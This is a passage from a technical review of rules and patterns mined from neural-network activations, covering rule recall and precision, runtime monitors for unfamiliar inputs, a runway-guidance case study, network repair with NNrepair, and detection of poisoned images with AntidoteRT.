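The replication's most useful finding is that recall varies widely between networks. Three MNIST networks had average recalls of 60%, 76% and 82%, all with precision above 99.5%. When one lymphoma network was trained on five different splits of the data, its average recall ranged from 67% to 90%.

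The researchers then tried all 375 groups of two, three or four digits. The best group was 0 and 6. The surprising pair of 1 and 6 also reached the top ten, but none of the groups they had chosen for visual similarity did. They concluded that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning. The ranking seems too unstable to support this. For the group "2 and 7", test recall was 75% in one training run and 93% after they retrained the same architecture on a different software version. Recall also depends on the tree, because a group of digits that the network represents differently may need several leaves, and each rule describes only one leaf.

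### Combining rules to raise recall

A simple remedy for this last problem is to use several leaves at once. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joins rules from the same tree with "or". An input can reach only one leaf, so no image counts twice and the recalls add up. For example, two rules with recalls of 72.5% and 27.5% together cover every image with the feature.

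Precision does not add up in this way, and it usually falls, because the smaller leaves are less reliable. Using up to ten rules per feature gave these test averages:

| Network | Recall, one rule | Recall, ten rules | Precision, one rule | Precision, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.55% | 85.31% | 99.72% | 98.83% |
| Lymphoma | 53.86% | 84.68% | 99.59% | 98.91% |
| Lymphoma, with dropout | 88.84% | 98.72% | 99.63% | 98.24% |

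(Dropout switches off random neurons during training.)

On MNIST, the average share of violations roughly quadrupled, from 0.28% to 1.17%. For one lymphoma type in the third network, precision fell from 99.57% to 93.51%. Formica and colleagues call the loss of precision negligible. A user who wants to retrieve images with a certain feature will probably accept it, but someone who relies on the rule in a safety argument may not.

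The combined rules are also much longer. On MNIST, reaching 95% training recall raised the average number of conditions from about 20 to 780. Rules that long can't be read as explanations, so they serve only as additional classifiers.

### Measuring test coverage by rules

In *Rule-Based Testing of Neural Networks* (2023), Usman, Sun and colleagues proposed a coverage metric based on learned rules as an alternative to neuron coverage. Gopinath and colleagues summarise the idea in their 2025 paper. The metric is meant to show how varied a set of tests is, how well it detects defects, and how sensitive it is to different kinds of input. The rules can also supply labels for unlabelled images.

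In its simplest form, such a metric is the share of rules that at least one test satisfies. The five-row example shows how it can differ from neuron coverage. Its tree has two pure leaves, "A on, B off" for class 1 and "A off" for the opposite. The tests (1, 0) and (4, 3) together turn on all four neurons, for 100% neuron coverage, but satisfy neither rule. The tests (0, −1) and (0, 1) together satisfy both rules.

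Rule coverage has the advantage that each rule is tied to an outcome, so an uncovered rule points to a kind of behaviour that the tests have missed. But the rules come from the training data, so behaviour that never occurred there has no rule. The 2025 summary gives no figures, so it does not show whether test sets with higher rule coverage find more faults.

Automatic labels carry over the rules' errors. With the MNIST rule for 2, about one label in 19 would be wrong. If the network and the rule label an image differently, a tester has good reason to check it. But the rules, like the mined specifications, come from the network itself, so if both label a 7 as a 2, the mistake goes unnoticed.

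### Rules for language models

Researchers have recently begun to look for similar rules in language models. *WASD* (2026) starts from a single prompt and looks for conditions on neuron values that are sufficient for the model's next token (a word or word fragment). Sufficiency here is statistical. It is defined over a probability distribution on a neighbourhood of the prompt and does not cover every possible text. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) also ties its rules to neurons. Its title refers to ablation, disabling parts of a model to see what changes. This would address a weakness of decision trees, which find neurons that accompany an outcome whether or not they contribute to it.

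*J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from language models fine-tuned as classifiers. It describes the rules as "checkpoint-specific, distribution-bounded approximations", meaning that they apply to one trained version of a model and to inputs like those in the data.

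## Case studies in monitoring, aircraft guidance and repair

Researchers have used recorded patterns to warn about doubtful answers, to check a network that steers aircraft on the ground, and to repair faulty networks. All the published figures come from benchmark datasets or flight simulator images, not from systems in everyday use.

### Warning about unfamiliar patterns

A *runtime monitor* checks a network's answers while the network is in use. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) presents one that warns when an input produces an activation pattern unlike those seen in training.

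1. After training, run the network on the training images again and record the on/off pattern of one ReLU layer near the output.
2. For each class, store the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly.
3. Choose a number γ, and also accept every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. (The number of differing neurons is called the *Hamming distance*.)
4. In use, look up each new pattern in the set for the predicted class, and warn if it is missing.

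Cheng and colleagues store the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact format in which a lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The format can handle about 200 neurons in practice, so for wider layers they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class score.

The choice of γ strongly affects which patterns the monitor accepts. Suppose the monitor for the small network with neurons A to D stores "C on, D off" for class 1. With γ = 1, it also accepts "C off, D off", the pattern of the two ties. With γ = 2, it accepts every pattern.

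Cheng and colleagues tried several values on MNIST and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, where they monitored only the stop sign. They report percentages, which fit the following counts:

| Data | Monitored neurons | γ | Images with a warning | Of these, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 0 | 766 of 10,000 | 82 |
| MNIST | 40 | 1 | 201 of 10,000 | 44 |
| MNIST | 40 | 2 | 60 of 10,000 | 19 |
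| Stop sign | 21 | 0 | 79 of 240 | 8 |
| Stop sign | 21 | 1 | 36 of 240 | 7 |
| Stop sign | 21 | 2 | 17 of 240 | 7 |
| Stop sign | 21 | 3 | 11 of 240 | 6 |

The MNIST network misclassified 119 images. With γ = 0, the monitor caught 69% of them, but nearly nine in ten warnings were false alarms. With γ = 2, it raised few false alarms but caught only 16% of the mistakes. The stop sign results look much better, since raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and made the monitor miss only two more mistakes. But these results come from 240 images, and the team used the same images to compare the values of γ.

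Even with γ = 0, the MNIST monitor missed 37 misclassified images. Each produced exactly the same pattern as at least one correctly classified training image of the digit the network wrongly predicted.

Every warning is genuine in the sense that the pattern is missing from the stored set, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify. But a missing pattern does not necessarily mean that the network has made an error. With γ = 2, 41 of the 60 warnings on MNIST were for correctly classified images. The team also tried the monitor on a network that identifies the car ahead for automated highway driving, but gives no figures for it.

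### What a small Hamming distance means

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups training data by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose on/off states differ, and gives a mathematical reason for using it. If two full activation patterns differ in a single neuron, the corresponding linear maps differ by a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. In the small network, turning B on at the edge of the region around (1, −2) changes the formula for y₁ from 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ to 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. The difference is −0.2(x₁ + x₂), a multiple of the value entering B.

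A simple change can still be large, because its size grows with that value. The result also applies only to full patterns, whereas Cheng's monitor checks one layer.

*TERMon* (2026) shows how a distance threshold can become too loose. Its initial design summarised each input's features in 24 bits, using random projections instead of ReLU statuses, and accepted any input whose bits were close enough to one of five reference patterns. Keeping false alarms low required a threshold of 10 differing bits, and 27.1% of all possible 24-bit strings fall within that distance of any single pattern.

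The same paper also tests a much simpler check, the standard deviation of the input alone. On images with severely altered contrast, this check detected 82.4% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while matching by summed Hamming distance detected 0.1%. Anyone proposing a pattern monitor should probably run a baseline like this first.

Other monitors record more than whether each neuron is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version that stores each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) studies radio receivers and uses as its baseline a method that clusters inputs by their activation values.

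*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, notes that the methods it presents do not settle which layer to monitor or how to handle familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

### Three monitors that look for mistakes

Some monitors learn from the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools that try to predict whether a network's answer is wrong. Despite its title, the paper reports a laboratory study on stored datasets.

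- *Prophecy* learns rules for correct and incorrect answers at several layers, and the layers vote.
- *SelfChecker* estimates how typical the values in each layer are of each class, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers favour a different class from the network's answer.
- *DeepInfer* works backwards from the output to conditions on the inputs, and counts how many of them a new input violates.

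The tests covered 29 small networks for tabular data (bank marketing, credit, house prices and diabetes) and one CIFAR-10 image classifier. Prophecy handled both types of data, but the team had to modify DeepInfer to run on images and SelfChecker to run on tables.

Pinconschi and colleagues rank the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. On the tabular networks, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker scored 0.68, DeepInfer 0.63 and Prophecy 0.06.

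The published counts behind these scores can't all be right. One of the bank networks misclassified 202 of its 1,058 test cases, yet the tables credit DeepInfer with detecting 597 of its mistakes and SelfChecker with detecting 538. For DeepInfer and Prophecy, exchanging the columns for true and false alarms makes the totals agree with the number of mistakes for all 30 networks, so the tables probably have these two columns the wrong way round. This changes the CIFAR-10 results as follows:

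| Monitor | Mistakes detected, published | False alarms, published | Mistakes detected, recounted | False alarms, recounted | Coefficient, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64.0% | 3.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 0.68 |
| DeepInfer | 89.5% | 26.7% | 76.3% | 48.9% | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 4.9% | 2.3% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 74.0% | 17.9% | 72.8% | 18.8% | 0.47 |

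(False alarms are a share of the correct answers.)

SelfChecker performs best on CIFAR-10 whether or not the training data is balanced between correct and incorrect examples. Prophecy does badly with the ordinary training data, on which the network made few mistakes. Balancing the data solves most of this problem, but Prophecy then flags almost one in five correct answers as possible mistakes.

The recount matters more for the tabular networks. Across all 29, DeepInfer flagged 47% of the mistakes and 48% of the correct answers, so it did no better than chance. Prophecy flagged 47% of the mistakes and 17% of the correct answers. More than half of its detections came from two bank networks that were right only 49% of the time, and without those two it caught 32% of the mistakes with a 14% false-alarm rate. SelfChecker's tabular results can't be corrected this way, because its table uses the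 same total of 538 mistakes for every bank network. I would therefore not rely on the published ranking, in which DeepInfer ranks best on average.

Two of the four authors, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, also develop Prophecy, but the apparent error favours one of its competitors. Prophecy was also faster than SelfChecker on CIFAR-10, checking the test images in 26 seconds instead of 23 minutes. In their 2025 paper, Gopinath and colleagues report that a newer version takes 70% less time on average because it evaluates the decision tree directly instead of searching through its rules.

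*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) proposes a different way to detect attacks, using heat maps of human-readable concepts. For each class, the method builds one summary map from clean images and another from adversarial ones. It flags a new image as adversarial if the image's map is more similar to the adversarial summary than to the clean one. Like the learned rules, this method requires examples of the failures it is meant to detect.

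### A network that follows the runway centre line

An aircraft on the ground has to follow the painted centre line of the taxiway or runway. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) used Prophecy to analyse a research prototype neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image. An industrial partner supplied the network, and the images came from the X-Plane flight simulator.

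The network returns two numbers instead of a class: the distance from the centre line in metres (y₀) and the angle to it in degrees (y₁). A controller would use them to steer. The researchers turned these numbers into yes-or-no properties of two kinds:

- *Correctness*: the estimate is within 1 metre, or within 5 degrees, of the true value.
- *Safety*: the estimated distance is at most 10 metres and the estimated angle at most 90 degrees.

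Decision trees trained on 13,885 images produced 396 patterns for correct estimates and 418 for incorrect ones, each with a support of at least ten. One pattern for a correct distance requires five neurons in the first dense layer to be off, and 1,792 images satisfy it. A pattern for an incorrect distance requires neuron 53, one of these five, to be on and sets conditions on six other neurons. The researchers found no patterns for unsafe outputs in this network, because its code keeps every output within the safety limits.

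On 2,777 test images, the paper reports very good precision for the patterns for correct estimates and precision above 70% for those for incorrect estimates. The network was too complex for Marabou, so these figures are the only support for its rules. The network also uses ELU, an activation function that curves smoothly below zero, so images with the same pattern need not share a linear formula.

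Kadron and colleagues also used GradCAM++, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that influence chosen neurons, to see what the patterns respond to. For the pattern above, it highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which experts consider the right place to look.

A map from one image can contain accidental details, so the team averaged the maps over consecutive frames that satisfy the same pattern. The patterns for a correct distance held over 62 sequences, the longest with 236 frames. Averaging over all 236 frames left only a tiny highlighted area, probably because the relevant feature moves across the picture as the aircraft moves. Shorter sequences gave clearer maps. In one sequence with incorrect estimates, the map highlighted a blue line on the ground, which may have caused the errors. This explanation is plausible, but nobody removed the line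 to see whether the estimates improved.

### Proofs about sequences of runway images

For solver proofs, the researchers used TinyNet, a much smaller network for the same task. It reduces each picture to 128 brightness values and has 32 hidden ReLU neurons. Its outputs can be safe or unsafe, and Prophecy found patterns for both. With a stricter limit of 5 metres, the best pattern for safe outputs had a support of 750, and the best for unsafe outputs had 259.

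The proofs start from a sequence of consecutive images that satisfy the same safe pattern. As in Prophecy's proving loop, the lowest and highest value of each input over the sequence define a box. Marabou then had to prove that

every input in the box that satisfies the pattern has |y₀| ≤ 10

The proof succeeded for 33 of the 111 sequences with at least five images. The longest proved sequence had 17 images, or nine when the limit was 8 or 5 metres. The box around a proved sequence contains infinitely many images besides the recorded ones, so the proof covers a region of inputs beyond the short recording.

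Some of the proofs also worked without the pattern, so in those cases the pattern only served to select the images. To test whether this selection helps, the team drew boxes around random sequences of safe images and obtained no proofs. This suggests that the selection helps, but if the random images were not consecutive frames, their boxes would have been much wider, which alone would have made them harder to prove.

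In a separate set of 58 sequences, Marabou found counterexamples for 19. Kadron and colleagues converted them back into full-size runway pictures, 17 of which still satisfied the pattern. Each counterexample shows only that the estimate exceeds 10 metres for one image. Kadron and colleagues describe the counterexamples as scenarios in which the aircraft could leave the runway, but this goes further than the evidence, because only a simulation with the controller could show where the aircraft would go.

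The successful proofs also do not show that the network estimates the aircraft's position correctly. A network that always output "0 metres" would satisfy the safety property on every image, even with the aircraft at the edge of the runway. The solver could not check the correctness property, which requires the true position for every image.

### Solving for better weights

Patterns can also serve as targets for repairing a network. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, treat the weights as the unknowns and keep the inputs fixed. Their tool builds on NeuroSPF and creates one corrected network, called an *expert*, for each class:

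1. Find a high-support pattern for correct answers of that class, and mark the neurons whose status differs on misclassified images of the class.
2. For each marked neuron, choose the incoming weights that carry more signal on the failing inputs than on the passing ones.
3. Add an unknown correction δ to each chosen weight and run the network concolically on failing and passing inputs. Each δ is zero in the concrete run and a symbol in the symbolic one.
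4. Ask the solver Z3 for corrections that make all these inputs satisfy the pattern.

The constraints stay linear because the corrections affect only one layer, and the values entering that layer are known numbers.

In the small network, suppose that (2, 1), currently a tie, should belong to class 1. The pattern for class 1 is "C on, D off". On this input A outputs 1 and B outputs 3, so C receives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and is off. The signal from B to C is stronger than on the passing input (1, 0), where it is only 0.2, while the signal from A is the same. The tool would therefore correct the weight from B, under these constraints:

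- 0.5 + 3(−0.2 + δ) > 0 for the failing input (2, 1)
- 0.5 + (−0.2 + δ) > 0 for the passing input (1, 0)

The correction δ = 0.05 satisfies both constraints and moves (2, 1) to class 1. It also moves every other input in the wedge where x₁ is positive and x₂ is between 3x₁/7 and 7x₁/13, although the constraints don't specify whether those inputs should belong to class 1.

NNrepair can also correct the last layer. It then needs no pattern, because the constraints directly require the correct class to have the highest score. The laboratory tests covered ordinary networks, networks with poisoned training data and networks under adversarial attack. The best results were:

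| Network | Repaired layer | Accuracy on the problem images | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weaker network | hidden | | 96.34% → 96.54% |
| MNIST, stronger network | hidden | | 98.89% → 98.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | last | | 81.04% → 81.20% |
| MNIST, poisoned | last | 10.38% → 55.94% | 98.63% → 95.52% |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | last | 15.89% → 19.66% | 72.26% → 71.65% |
| MNIST, adversarial | last | 28.37% → 38.77% | 97.87% → 94.73% |

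The gains on the ordinary networks range from two to 20 images out of 10,000. The team tried several ways of combining the experts and reports the one that did best on the test images, so part of these gains may be luck. They advise users to choose the combination method on separate validation data.

The large gain on poisoned MNIST images is unlikely to be due to chance, but it came from a last-layer repair that did not use activation patterns. The pattern-based repair of the hidden layer gained only 1.81 points on those images. It lost less on ordinary images, 0.01 points instead of 3.11, and Usman and colleagues still consider it the more promising approach for large networks.

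The solver guarantees the required pattern, or the required class in a last-layer repair, only for the inputs it was given. That guarantee can be lost when the tool averages the corrections of several hidden-layer experts into one network. The experts can instead run side by side, but this made one MNIST network almost eight times slower with all ten experts and three times slower with the best three. According to the paper, the method offers no formal guarantees, and its success has to be measured on test data.

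### Catching poisoned images

In a poisoning attack, someone adds a *trigger*, such as a small white square, to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained network then works normally until the trigger appears. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AntidoteRT*, reproduced such attacks in the laboratory:

| Data | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success with the trigger |
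|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.95% | 97.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.24% | 94.36% |
| Traffic signs | 96.29% | 97.24% |

A test with clean images alone would hardly reveal these attacks. AntidoteRT leaves the weights unchanged and intercepts suspicious images instead.

The monitor starts with labelled test images, some of them poisoned. From these, Prophecy learns threshold rules for correct and incorrect answers at the last dense layer before the output. Most mistakes in a poisoned network should lead to the attacker's chosen class, so the incorrect-answer rule with the highest support reveals that class. The monitor keeps all the rules for misclassification into that class and flags any new image that satisfies one of them.

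The assumption about mistakes is reasonable even for the CIFAR-10 network, which misclassifies about 18% of clean images. A thousand clean images would produce about 178 ordinary mistakes, or about 18 per class if spread evenly. A few dozen poisoned images would stand out against that.

To restore the correct label, AntidoteRT compares GradCAM++ maps of images that satisfy a mistake rule with maps of correctly classified images. The pixels that matter much more for the mistakes probably belong to the trigger. The tool turns these pixels black and runs the network again. In the paper's example, this restores the correct class of a traffic sign with a white patch in one corner.

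Covering the trigger works only if it occupies a limited part of the image. Another test used an attack that gives the whole image a sunset look, which differs for each image. The attack succeeded 99.66% of the time on CIFAR-10. Because there is no patch to cover, the tool uses the learned patterns to guess the correct label.

Usman and colleagues report that AntidoteRT detects and repairs more poisoned inputs than two earlier defences, NeuralCleanse and STRIP. This result, like those for NNrepair and the runway networks, comes from the tool's developers, and Gopinath and Păsăreanu co-wrote all three papers. An independent test would be especially useful here because the comparison depends on what information each defence is given. AntidoteRT needs poisoned examples with their true labels, so someone must already have noticed the attack or its effects. An image with a different trigger may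 satisfy none of the learned rules, in which case the monitor would accept the network's output.
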